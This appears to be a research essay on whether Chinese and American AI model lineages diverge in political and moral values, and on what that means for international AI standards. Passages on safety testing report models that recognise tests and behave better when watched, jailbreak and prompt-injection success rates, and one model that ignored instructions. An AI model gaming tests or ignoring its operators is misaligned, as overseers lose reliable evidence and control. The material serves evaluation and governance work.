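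Models trained on the output of Chinese models don't always inherit their political positions. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 did inherit its restrictions, though imperfectly, so the outcome probably depends on which answers the developer uses for training.

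Aleph Alpha argues that Chinese influence has reached an American company in the same way. In Aleph Alpha's test, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 gave the party line in 17% of its answers. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha traces this to roughly 3,500 records that DeepSeek and Qwen models had produced for Nvidia's training data. These make up less than 0.04% of the dataset's 9.3 million records. Such a small share could matter if it included most of the examples about Chinese politics. But the explanation remains a guess without a version of the model trained on the same data minus those records. State media in the pretraining text could have had a similar effect.

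### Whose position counts as neutral

All these political scores depend on the evaluator's idea of a good answer. Ozerov openly uses the standard of a Western liberal democracy. The American government's evaluations also have a political purpose. In NIST's announcement of an earlier CAISI report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it gains if customers distrust Chinese models.

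Chinese tests have their own standards, so the same answer could lower a model's score on Aleph Alpha's benchmark and raise it on a Chinese one. The China Media Project (2025) examined two widely used Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, which use real exam questions on subjects such as history, literature and traffic rules. Much of their content corrects a cultural bias in tests written for American models. But CMMLU also has a section on security studies, with questions about China's armed forces and American military strategy, which the China Media Project sees as serving the party-state's political needs.

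The neutral point matters less for comparing models than for judging each one on its own. If a Chinese tester moved the zero on Ozerov's scale by half a point, every model's score would change by half a point and the gaps between models would stay the same. The choice of questions affects comparisons more. All these tests concentrate on subjects that are sensitive in China, where one would expect Chinese models to stand out. A test about the history of American foreign policy could rank the models quite differently.

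Separating questions of fact from questions of principle would also help. A model that denies that the Chinese state has held people in camps in Xinjiang is factually wrong in any country, but informed people disagree about whether social order should come before freedom of speech. A single score for pro-China lean combines both kinds of question, so a model that gives false information could get the same score as one that accurately presents a view the tester dislikes.

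### Refusals and scoring

A refusal shows that a model won't discuss a subject, but not how it would otherwise have answered. This matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. A refusal is less restrictive than a false answer in one respect, since the user can see that something is missing and look elsewhere.

Researchers must still decide how to count refusals. Ozerov's charts let readers score them as neutral, score them as fully pro-China or leave them out. Suppose a model refuses two-thirds of the questions, and three-quarters of the answers it does give are pro-China and the others critical. Its score is 0.17 if refusals count as neutral, 0.83 if they count as fully pro-China and 0.50 if the researcher leaves them out. None of these methods is obviously wrong. A lineage that replaced its refusals with official answers could move up or down the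 scale depending on the method, so anyone tracking the gap over time needs to use the same method throughout.

The same problem affects the moral surveys. When Haslett and colleagues gave the models a Chinese or American persona, more of them answered, and the team had to exclude three models instead of five. Whether a model refused to rate abortion evidently depended on the prompt as well as on the model.

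### Answers and conduct

Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a model will do. A model may rate loyalty to one's country at 3 out of 5 and still write a fiercely patriotic speech on request. Even if Chinese and American models gave identical survey answers, they might differ in how they help someone deciding whether to divorce.

To get closer to ordinary use, Ozerov gave models tasks only indirectly related to politics. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Users will probably notice a lean when they ask for a direct opinion, but they can easily miss a phrase in a finished document.

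Some models also recognise that they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. During one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

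Awareness of this kind can make two models look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference between them. For example, two models might each misbehave in 20% of real situations but always behave well when they recognise a test. If the first recognises half of its tests and the second a tenth, the first will misbehave in 10% of tests and the second in 18%. The second would look almost twice as dangerous, although the two are equally dangerous in real use.

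Question format also affects this. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, the models reasoned much more often about which answer the tester expected. Open-ended questions may therefore better show how a model normally behaves. The moral surveys all use fixed scales, so Chinese and American models could seem similar partly because both can recognise a questionnaire and give respectable answers. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models Haslett and colleagues used.

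### Harmful requests

For safety, whether a model helps someone with bad intentions matters more than its opinion of divorce. Chinese models looked far worse in early comparisons. CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. For example, an attacker could plant such instructions in an email to get an AI agent to reveal passwords.

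The evaluation also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's model responded to 94% of malicious requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models.

A newer Chinese model did better on some of the same problems. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available attacks took control of GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent. CAISI then used an automated search to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones.

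GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. But it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to turn software flaws into working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had weak safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped develop and carry out attacks without objecting in a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

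In these tests, however, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, but ran the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This is the right comparison for judging what the public can obtain, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters. But it may exaggerate the gap between the models' values, since some of the American refusals may have come from separate filtering software.

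The gap may also reflect how much money and time each company spends on safety training. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without changing the model's views on family or government. GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese developer can do well on at least some tests. The high compliance rates are not a sign that Chinese users or raters approve of cyberattacks.

Evidence on obedience to ordinary instructions is thinner. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, the model completed three of 13 complex cyberattacks at least once, Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model. A finding about one model can't establish a national difference. None of these government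 evaluations measures deception. To compare Chinese and American models on deception, researchers would need to give both the same realistic tasks, with the same filters on or off, and check how often each model recognised that it was being tested.

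## Whether successive releases have moved apart

Comparisons at a single date can't show whether D(t), the distance between two lineages, is growing. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test of asking several generations of models from both lineages the same moral and political questions in the same languages. Two studies with other aims each contain enough figures for a rough calculation. Neither shows steady growth, though one calculation relies on a distorted map and the other on scores only loosely related to values.

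### The 106-model study

Zhang and colleagues have the largest collection of value profiles. They put 150,000 queries, mostly in English, to each of 106 models and compared the results with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Most models don't resemble any national population. They are further from even the closest country than the two most dissimilar countries are from each other (0.484 by the Wasserstein measure).

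Leading Chinese and American models often have similar values, which are uncommon among people. Of the five human types that the team identified, GPT-5, DeepSeek's chat model and Kimi K2 are all closest to the rarest, which makes up a tenth of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Kimi K2 has the same top three values as GPT-3.5. The exceptions also come from both countries, as ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are closest to a different type.

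Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more concentrated over successive releases, meaning that each model's answers vary less around their centre. It would be easy to read this as convergence between the families, but the distance measure shows why that doesn't follow. For a single value, if two models' answers have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂, the Wasserstein distance W is given by:

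W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If the centres of two models' answers stay one point apart while both spreads shrink from 0.4 to 0.1, the models become easier to tell apart because their answers overlap less.

The tightening is also less regular than the summary suggests. It is clearest in a series that starts with GPT-2, which only continues text. Among the chat models, however, the published spread rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

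The study doesn't report distances between families, but its appendix places many models on a two-dimensional map, giving each one's distance d from the human centre and an angle θ. If all the angles start from the same axis, the distance between two models is:

gap² = d₁² + d₂² − 2 · d₁ · d₂ · cos(θ₁ ± θ₂)

The angles have no sign, so the formula gives a range for each pair. The minus sign applies if the two models are on the same side of the axis, and the plus sign applies if they are on opposite sides.

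| Models compared | Gap between base models | Gap between tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Llama 2 7B (2023) | 1.7–2.8 | 1.8–2.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 3 8B (early 2024) | 5.0–5.3 | 1.7–2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B (later in 2024) | 2.4–2.5 | 6.1–8.0 |

Across successive releases, the base models move apart and then back together, while the tuned models stay close and then jump apart. The jump is largely due to tuned Qwen2.5 7B, which has an angle of 64 degrees. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same release has an angle of 8 degrees, so the jump may be weak evidence about the Qwen family.

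The map is also unreliable for measuring distance, because its method, UMAP, keeps similar profiles close together but distorts longer distances. GPT-4.1 is further from the human average than GPT-4o on the ten original values, but nearer on the map. Anyone with the ten scores for each model could quickly calculate the real distances, which would be worth doing before drawing a trend from this table.

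### Chinese and Western releases side by side

*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't measure the distance between Chinese and Western models' values at successive dates, though it sounds more like the missing test than any other study does. It covers more than 20 models from the two groups and discusses changes across model generations. The "divergent regional development trajectories" it describes are mostly differences in method, such as more multilingual data in China and more experiments with architecture in the West.

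The clearest trend in a 2024 study of moral dilemmas with two defensible answers concerns how well models understand the task. Newer models from both regions more often make the same choice when a researcher rewords a dilemma. Models from both regions usually put truth before loyalty and the community before the individual. How well models match each country's survey answers shows no such steady trend. The paper's term "temporal stability" could mislead, since it refers to whether a model keeps its position as one dilemma escalates through several steps.

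Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a better basis for calculation in *The Moving Target*. They tested three generations each of two Chinese model families, Yi and Qwen, and two Western ones, France's Mistral and Google's Gemma. They gave every model the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover common misconceptions, social stereotypes, hateful text and when to refuse a request. The table gives the average difference between two families' scores in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

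| Generation | Chinese–Western pairs | Pairs from the same side |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Second | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Third | 7.6 | 10.1 |

The gap between Chinese and Western families doesn't grow, and it is no larger than the gap between families from the same side.

Individual families' scores on a benchmark, however, changed by 8.0 points on average from one release to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation of unchanged models. If those changes had been independent random steps, the Chinese–Western gap would have grown from about 8 points to 14 and then 18. It stayed near 8, which suggests that something keeps all four families within a common range. Shared data and similar safety training targets are plausible causes.

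These scores measure accuracy and caution more than values. Two developers could agree on which text is hateful and still train models that give different answers about divorce. All the models also have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

### One family, version after version

The sharpest change in a Chinese model family is in DeepSeek's answers about politics. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) analyses tests in which the non-profit SpeechMap.ai put 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China to successive versions. Asked in Chinese, the V3 model of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions. R1, which was built on V3 and released the next month, gave complete answers to 30%. The May 2025 update, R1-0528, gave complete answers to 2%, and most of its other answers repeated official stock phrases.

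In English, the same update was slightly more open than the original R1. The gap between DeepSeek and Western models therefore probably widened in Chinese and narrowed a little in English. Nobody reported how a Western model family answered the same questions on the same dates, though the foreign models in Pan and Xu's study changed little over a longer period.

China Media Project attributes the tightening to official attention. DeepSeek's chief executive met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting the company's model. This explanation fits the fall from 30% to 2% well, but it fits the fall from 52% to 30% less well, because most of that fall must have come from work done before R1 made the company famous.

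Whatever the cause, a series that has reached 2% has little room to fall further, so this looks more like an imposed difference than the start of a gap that will keep growing. Later results don't suggest that each new Chinese model is more pro-government than the last. In Ozerov's 2026 test, R1 was still among the six most pro-China models, alongside models released more than a year later.

Western model families also change abruptly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured whether models treat matched subjects from the American left and right alike, for instance when asked to criticise Obama and then Reagan. Scores for successive GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models rose and fell without a steady trend. Among recent models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5% and Grok 4.3 scored 48.4%. These two models from the same company differ by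 19 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro (56.0%) and GPT-5.5 (57.2%) differ by about one.

A model's behavior can change between versions released under the same name. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The last version was about 50 percentage points less likely than the earlier ones to try to persuade users to commit physical violence.

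There is less evidence on moral judgements. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Updates to open-weight families moved their answers towards or away from human judgements with no clear pattern. Gemini stayed at a distance of about 0.9 from human judgements through version 1.5 Pro Preview, and later versions were at about 1.1. A family that moves away from human judgements hasn't necessarily moved away from other families, since they may all be moving in the same direction.

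### What else could change the gap

Newer models are often larger, and size alone can shift a profile. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters are 0.70, 0.91 and 0.77 from the human average. That range is wider than the 0.15 fall between Qwen2.5 7B (0.91) and Qwen3 8B (0.76). *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a small sample, that more capable models from every major provider were further from the average American adult. Comparing a small early model from one country with a large recent one from the other could therefore make an effect of size look like divergence.

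Developers also change their post-training between releases. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models cluster near the political centre, while most of the tuned versions lean left. On Zhang and colleagues' map, tuning increased Llama 3.1 8B's distance from the human centre from 1.7 to 7.7 and reduced Qwen3 8B's from 5.6 to 1.8. A new set of example answers could therefore create a gap in one release, without it building up over earlier generations, so the missing study needs both base and tuned models.

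Contact creates the opposite problem. If distillation is moving Qwen's values towards Claude's, it could conceal the effect of local feedback pushing them away. D(t) would stay flat if nothing were pushing the lineages apart, but also if contact were offsetting such a push. In the second case, the gap would start to grow if governments managed to cut off the contact.

*Only a Little to the Left* gave the same models two political questionnaires and found different amounts of bias in most of the tuned ones. The trend for DeepSeek could also depend on the questions asked. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an earlier test with other questions, had already found that DeepSeek's answers followed the Party line, so a comparison starting from that test might show much less tightening than SpeechMap.ai found.

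Measured censorship also depends on which version of a model is tested and how it is accessed. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its audit of the full R1 model, through DeepSeek's official interface, found far less censorship than another team found in small models distilled from R1. A series that tested the small models one year and the official interface the next would have shown a drop in censorship that never happened.

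Reasoning before answering can completely hide a change in a model's values. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. A model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off it had clearly become more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. Most early models in a long series didn't reason before answering and most recent ones do, so comparing them without accounting for this would mix changes in values with changes in how well reasoning hides them.

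### A test for divergence

Much of the missing study could be done now, because the weights of old Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Llama and Gemma models are still available. One team could put the same questions to all of them in the same month, through the same software, which would remove the problem of changed tests. Closed models are harder to study because companies retire them. Google changed the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice during the design of *It's the Thought that Counts*. For GPT and Claude, somebody has to record answers to a fixed set of questions while each version is still available.

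The study needs at least two Chinese and two Western lineages. It should measure the excess gap, which is the average gap between Chinese and Western lineages minus the average gap between lineages from the same side. In Fan and colleagues' data, the excess gap is −1.3 points in the first generation, 0.5 in the second and −2.5 in the third. If the excess gap rises, the two ecosystems are separating. If the gap between Chinese and Western lineages rises but the excess gap doesn't, lineages are drifting apart everywhere, and the drift has little to do with nationality.

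The questions should cover general morality, politically sensitive subjects and subjects that few texts discuss, where chance drift should appear first. Each should come in several wordings and in Chinese, English and a third language. SpeechMap.ai used Finnish, which is sensible because neither government has much reason to care what a model says in it. Tuned models should answer with reasoning on and off. Base models don't reliably answer questions, but researchers can compare the probabilities the models give to different endings of the same sentence.

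Random error can inflate the measured distance. If two copies of one model answer 19 survey items, and each average answer has a random error of 0.2 points, they will seem to be around √(19 × 2 × 0.2²), or 1.2 points, apart. Researchers can correct for this by collecting the answers in two separate batches, calculating the difference between the models on each item in each batch, multiplying each item's two differences, and adding up the products. The errors in the two batches are unrelated, so they cancel on average, and the sum estimates the true squared distance.

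The team should also measure how much each model's answers vary when nothing has changed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models gave the same answers to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so 85.6% of the time after a few days. A change in a tenth of the answers would therefore be unusual for the Claude models but normal for that GPT model. Kaplan adds a check that involves fine-tuning a copy of a model by a known amount and seeing whether the test detects the change. A team that finds no divergence can then state how large a divergence it could have missed.

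Three generations are probably too few to show whether the gap is growing. If it grows by 0.1 points per generation and each measurement has an error of 0.1, the growth rate estimated from three generations has an error of 0.07, which is too large to rule out zero growth. With five generations the error falls to 0.03, and growth of 0.1 would be detectable. Real releases vary more than this, as Fan and colleagues' results show, so the study would also need more lineages.

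An archive of released models can show whether the gap grows, but it is weak evidence of why, because outsiders can't rerun DeepSeek's or OpenAI's training. To study the causes, researchers would need to train small lineages of their own. They could start from one open base model, train some lineages on Chinese feedback and others on American feedback, and repeat each with several random seeds. Some lineages would also receive outputs from the other group's models, and others would have to follow an added content rule. Researchers would need to interpret differences between seeds cautiously, since selection can amplify chance differences.

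| Source of change | Gap over generations | Reruns with new seeds | Base and tuned models | Lineages from the same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance drift | Grows, ever more slowly | End in different places | Both drift | Separate just as fast |
| Selection | Grows while the judges' preferences remain unmet or keep moving apart | Mostly move the same way | Tuned models first, later bases if they train on tuned models' text | Separate less if their judges agree |
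| Imposed difference | Jumps when a rule arrives, then stays flat | Jump at the same point | Mainly tuned models, unless the rule covers pretraining data | Jump together under a national rule |
| Contact | Shrinks or stops growing after an exchange begins | Move towards the source | Depends on the stage at which the foreign text enters | Separate if only one of them imports |

Chance drift and selection could look alike in the archive because each lineage exists only once. The excess gap helps to separate them, since chance drift shouldn't widen it on average. Selection and an imposed rule are harder to distinguish on politically sensitive subjects, where Chinese raters and Chinese regulators may want the same answer. Selection is therefore best studied through questions on which regulators have no position, such as whether an adult child should lend money to a careless parent. If the excess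 gap on such questions rose over five generations of similar-sized models, in base models as well as tuned ones, the rise would be hard to explain except by divergence.

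## What divergence would mean for common alignment standards

Nobody knows yet whether Chinese and American lineages are diverging in their values, but governments are already negotiating rules meant for both. How much divergence would matter depends on the kind of rule. A *process standard* covers how developers test a model, document it and report incidents. A *limit on conduct* forbids particular acts by a model, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people or deceiving the people who oversee the model. A *specification of values* describes how a model should weigh competing goods, such as how far to respect an adult's choices when their family objects.

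China's national safety standard combines a process (reassessment after important updates), a limit on conduct (refusal of forbidden questions) and part of a specification (socialist core values) in one document.

### One English test and its successors

Suppose a model passes an international test in English in 2026. Its developer then tunes each successor on feedback from local users, most of whom write in another language, and nobody repeats the test.

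If the test checked a specification of values, a growing gap would eventually make the specification impossible for everyone to meet. Suppose the specification sets a target score on some question, on a scale from 1 to 10, and accepts any model within w points of it. Two lineages can both pass only if the distance between them satisfies

D(t) ≤ 2w

With a tolerance of one point, two lineages can both meet the standard only if they are at most two points apart. If the gap starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.3 per generation, at least one lineage fails from the sixth generation on, wherever the negotiators put the target. Doubling the tolerance postpones the failure to the twelfth generation, but models up to four points apart can then both meet the standard.

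Real specifications use words instead of scores, which makes the failure harder to see. Two developers could endorse the same sentence about respecting users' autonomy while their models apply it in opposite ways. If each developer uses its own latest model to judge compliance, both models will probably pass.

Divergence affects limits on conduct less, because a model that stays within them complies however much its values differ from those of other models. Two models could disagree completely about divorce and both refuse to help make nerve gas. Local feedback could still accidentally move a lineage closer to breaking a limit, for instance if raters' preference for fuller answers to chemistry questions also led to slightly fewer refusals.

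The next table uses invented numbers. The 2026 model helps with one dangerous request in 1,000 in every language. Each round of feedback doubles the odds that it helps in the local language and leaves the odds in English unchanged. To pass the test, the model must refuse all 300 dangerous requests.

| Model | Dangerous requests it helps with in the local language | Chance of passing in the local language | Chance of passing in English |
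|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 0.1% | 74% | 74% |
| First successor | 0.2% | 55% | 74% |
| Second successor | 0.4% | 30% | 74% |
| Third successor | 0.8% | 9% | 74% |
| Fourth successor | 1.6% | 1% | 74% |

In this example, a single test of the fourth successor in the local language would almost certainly reveal the problem, whereas repeating the English test for every successor would not. Real feedback probably affects several languages at once, so the difference between languages would be less sharp. But Chinese models' political answers already vary with the language of the question, and refusals could too.

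Two lineages can break a limit without diverging, for example if both become more willing to help with weapons at the same rate. Anyone enforcing a limit on conduct therefore needs to measure each lineage against that limit, and the distance between lineages matters less.

A ban on deceiving overseers is harder to separate from values. Developers in both countries could agree that a model must not hide its abilities from the people testing it. They are much less likely to agree on whether a model that repeats a false official account of Xinjiang counts as deceiving anyone. A ban that both sides could enforce would probably have to be limited to what a model tells its developers and testers about itself.

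Divergence can affect even a process standard, which requires developers to run tests and file reports whatever values their models have, because the process includes judgements that developers increasingly leave to models. Suppose a judging model scores the severity of incidents from 1 to 10, and the developer must report any that score at least 7. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the developer reports about 23 incidents in every 1,000. If a later judge in the same lineage scores the same incidents one point lower, the developer reports about one in every 1,000. Both judges have followed the procedure correctly, but a foreign regulator who compared the reports would conclude that the models had become much safer.

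### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi last met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule limits conduct, though it applies to armed forces more than to models.

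The official Chinese account is more general. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but they do not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

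Even a precise rule of this kind would let a model's values influence decisions. An officer who chooses a strike from a list of options is involved in the decision, but if a model ranked the options, the ranking reflects how that model weighs civilian lives against speed.

The two governments also agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they added a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each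 side would have to tell the other. Without a shared definition, the channel has the same weakness as the incident reports in the example, because each side decides for itself what is serious.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also hoped to exchange norms for testing models, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Such an exchange could lead to tests that both countries repeat on each new model. Neither Bessent's published remarks after the meeting nor the Chinese account mentions an agreement on the exchange. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

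### International bodies and expert texts

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed and which has its headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, and ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). At least five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States is not a member.

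Nearly any model could in practice satisfy "beneficial, safe and fair", though the phrase could be the start of a specification of values. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists more concrete functions, including harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These mostly concern process, but they could affect values indirectly. If members build their assistants on the same open Chinese models, the lineages within the organisation will have a common ancestor.

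The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both China and the United States, also discussed AI in November. *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese chair's statement to that effect. Countries can easily agree on safe use in general, so the statement gives little idea of what they would require from a developer.

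The main expert texts mostly inform standards without setting any. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on the risks of advanced AI but makes no policy recommendations. In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, scientists from China, the United States and other countries jointly listed research priorities in risk assessment, development and control. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. It asked the panel for assessments that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it.

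China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, gives developers and users guidance on risks that include help with weapons and loss of human control. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, with risk assessments, monitoring and regular audits. A company can get its management system certified whatever values its models have.

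| Text or body | Kind of standard | Retesting of successive versions | Testing in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreements of 2026 | Process, and a limit on military conduct | None announced | None announced |
| WAICO | Mainly process | Not among the functions announced | Not among the functions announced |
| International AI Safety Report | None; summarises evidence | Sets no tests | Sets no tests |
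| Singapore Consensus | None; lists research priorities | Sets no tests | Sets no tests |
| UN panel and dialogue | None; assessments and talks | Set no tests | Set no tests |
| China's governance framework | Mostly process, with some limits on conduct | Required by the separate national standard after important updates | No required list of languages |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Regular monitoring, but the organisation chooses the tests | Left to the organisation |

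China's domestic rules therefore contain the clearest duty to retest. A developer outside China could pass a test in English in 2026, keep its management certificate up to date and never test a successor model in the language its users speak.

### Universal and local values

Some scientists on both sides support a short list of universal limits. In March 2024, a group that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed five "red lines". Under the proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take steps to unduly increase its power, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. It should also be unable to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do these things.

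The argument for such a list is that some outcomes are bad for every government. An engineered pandemic, for example, would harm both governments that censor the press and governments that protect it. Two countries can also agree to forbid an act without agreeing on why it is wrong, so a list of acts requires much less agreement than a moral theory.

Critics can object that the list leaves out most of what models do. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their families, work and politics, and a lineage could slowly shift their opinions without crossing any of the five lines. Supporters can reply that people disagree about these subjects, so no treaty should settle them, and that a longer list would lose signatories.

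Vague wording is a more serious problem. In September, Xi told Trump that humans must keep control of AI, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Few people would disagree, but a Chinese regulator may take this to include state control over what a model says, which critics of China's rules want to protect users from. The two sides can write down several hundred weapons requests that every model must refuse, but nobody has an equivalent for human control, so countries may be able to enforce only some of the five lines.

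Other researchers treat differences between countries as something a good model should reproduce. In their audit of Chinese and Western models, Liu and colleagues compare each model's answers with separate Chinese and American survey results. They want each model to match the people it serves, including the spread of their opinions. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a question with several possible answers is

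Σ p · ln(p / q)

where p is the share of people who give an answer, q is the share of the model's responses that give it, and the sum covers all the answers. A perfect match scores zero. Suppose 60% of a country's people accept some practice and 40% reject it. A model that accepts it in 95% of its responses scores 0.56, while one that is evenly split scores 0.02. The measure therefore penalises a model that repeats the majority view much more than one that is slightly too undecided. This partly answers the objection that "national values" are merely the majority's values.

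A harder objection is that a country's models may not represent its people. Liu and colleagues found that models from both sides under-represent younger people and adapt poorly to other cultures. All the Chinese models that Haslett's team tested on general morality answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. A treaty that let every country's models keep their own values would protect the values of a few developers and whatever data they used. Supporters of such a treaty could reply that this is a reason to improve the models. Liu and colleagues propose fine-tuning on survey answers, but conclude that models can't yet handle complex moral dilemmas across cultures without human oversight.

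If public opinion in two countries moves apart, models that match each population must move apart too, and the pluralist would count this divergence as a success. A regulator would need survey data from each date to distinguish this change from drift or selection.

The Chinese government gives authority over values to the state rather than to surveys. Its domestic rules require core socialist values, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks companies to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when they supply AI abroad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The government's premises are that a state is responsible for public order, that a foreign model brings foreign values with it, and that no outside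 body has a better claim to decide. Small countries without their own developers may find the second premise especially persuasive.

One objection is that a government's values can differ from its people's. Chinese models refused many requests to organise peaceful activity even in support of a government, which does not look like something the public demanded. National control can also affect people elsewhere, since developers export their models and other companies train on the models' answers. A defender of the Chinese approach can reply that foreigners are free to change the models they download. *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), an opinion column in the state-run China Daily, argues that organisations can inspect and modify open Chinese models and run them locally, whereas commercial secrecy makes closed American ones hard to examine. This reply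 works for companies with engineers and test data, but it is less useful to ordinary users. An edited model can also still be biased even if it no longer refuses requests.

The column also argues that scrutiny should be based on technical evidence rather than national origin. It lists incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models to show that American models aren't inherently safer. This is a fair argument against judging models by nationality, but it doesn't establish that Chinese and American models are equally safe, because a list of incidents doesn't show how often each fails.

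The American government has been the most prominent opponent of shared rules. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. One argument against a shared value standard in particular is that it will favour whoever writes it, and that governments will then use it against their rivals' companies. Some people who reject a value standard would still accept technical tests.

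But a test of harmful behaviour needs a definition of harm. Testers have to decide whether advice on organising a protest is dangerous, and Chinese and American officials would decide differently. Someone who rejects all value standards could respond by testing only for harms that everyone condemns, such as help with biological weapons. That position is very close to the scientists' short list, and the remaining dispute is over whether an international body should enforce it.

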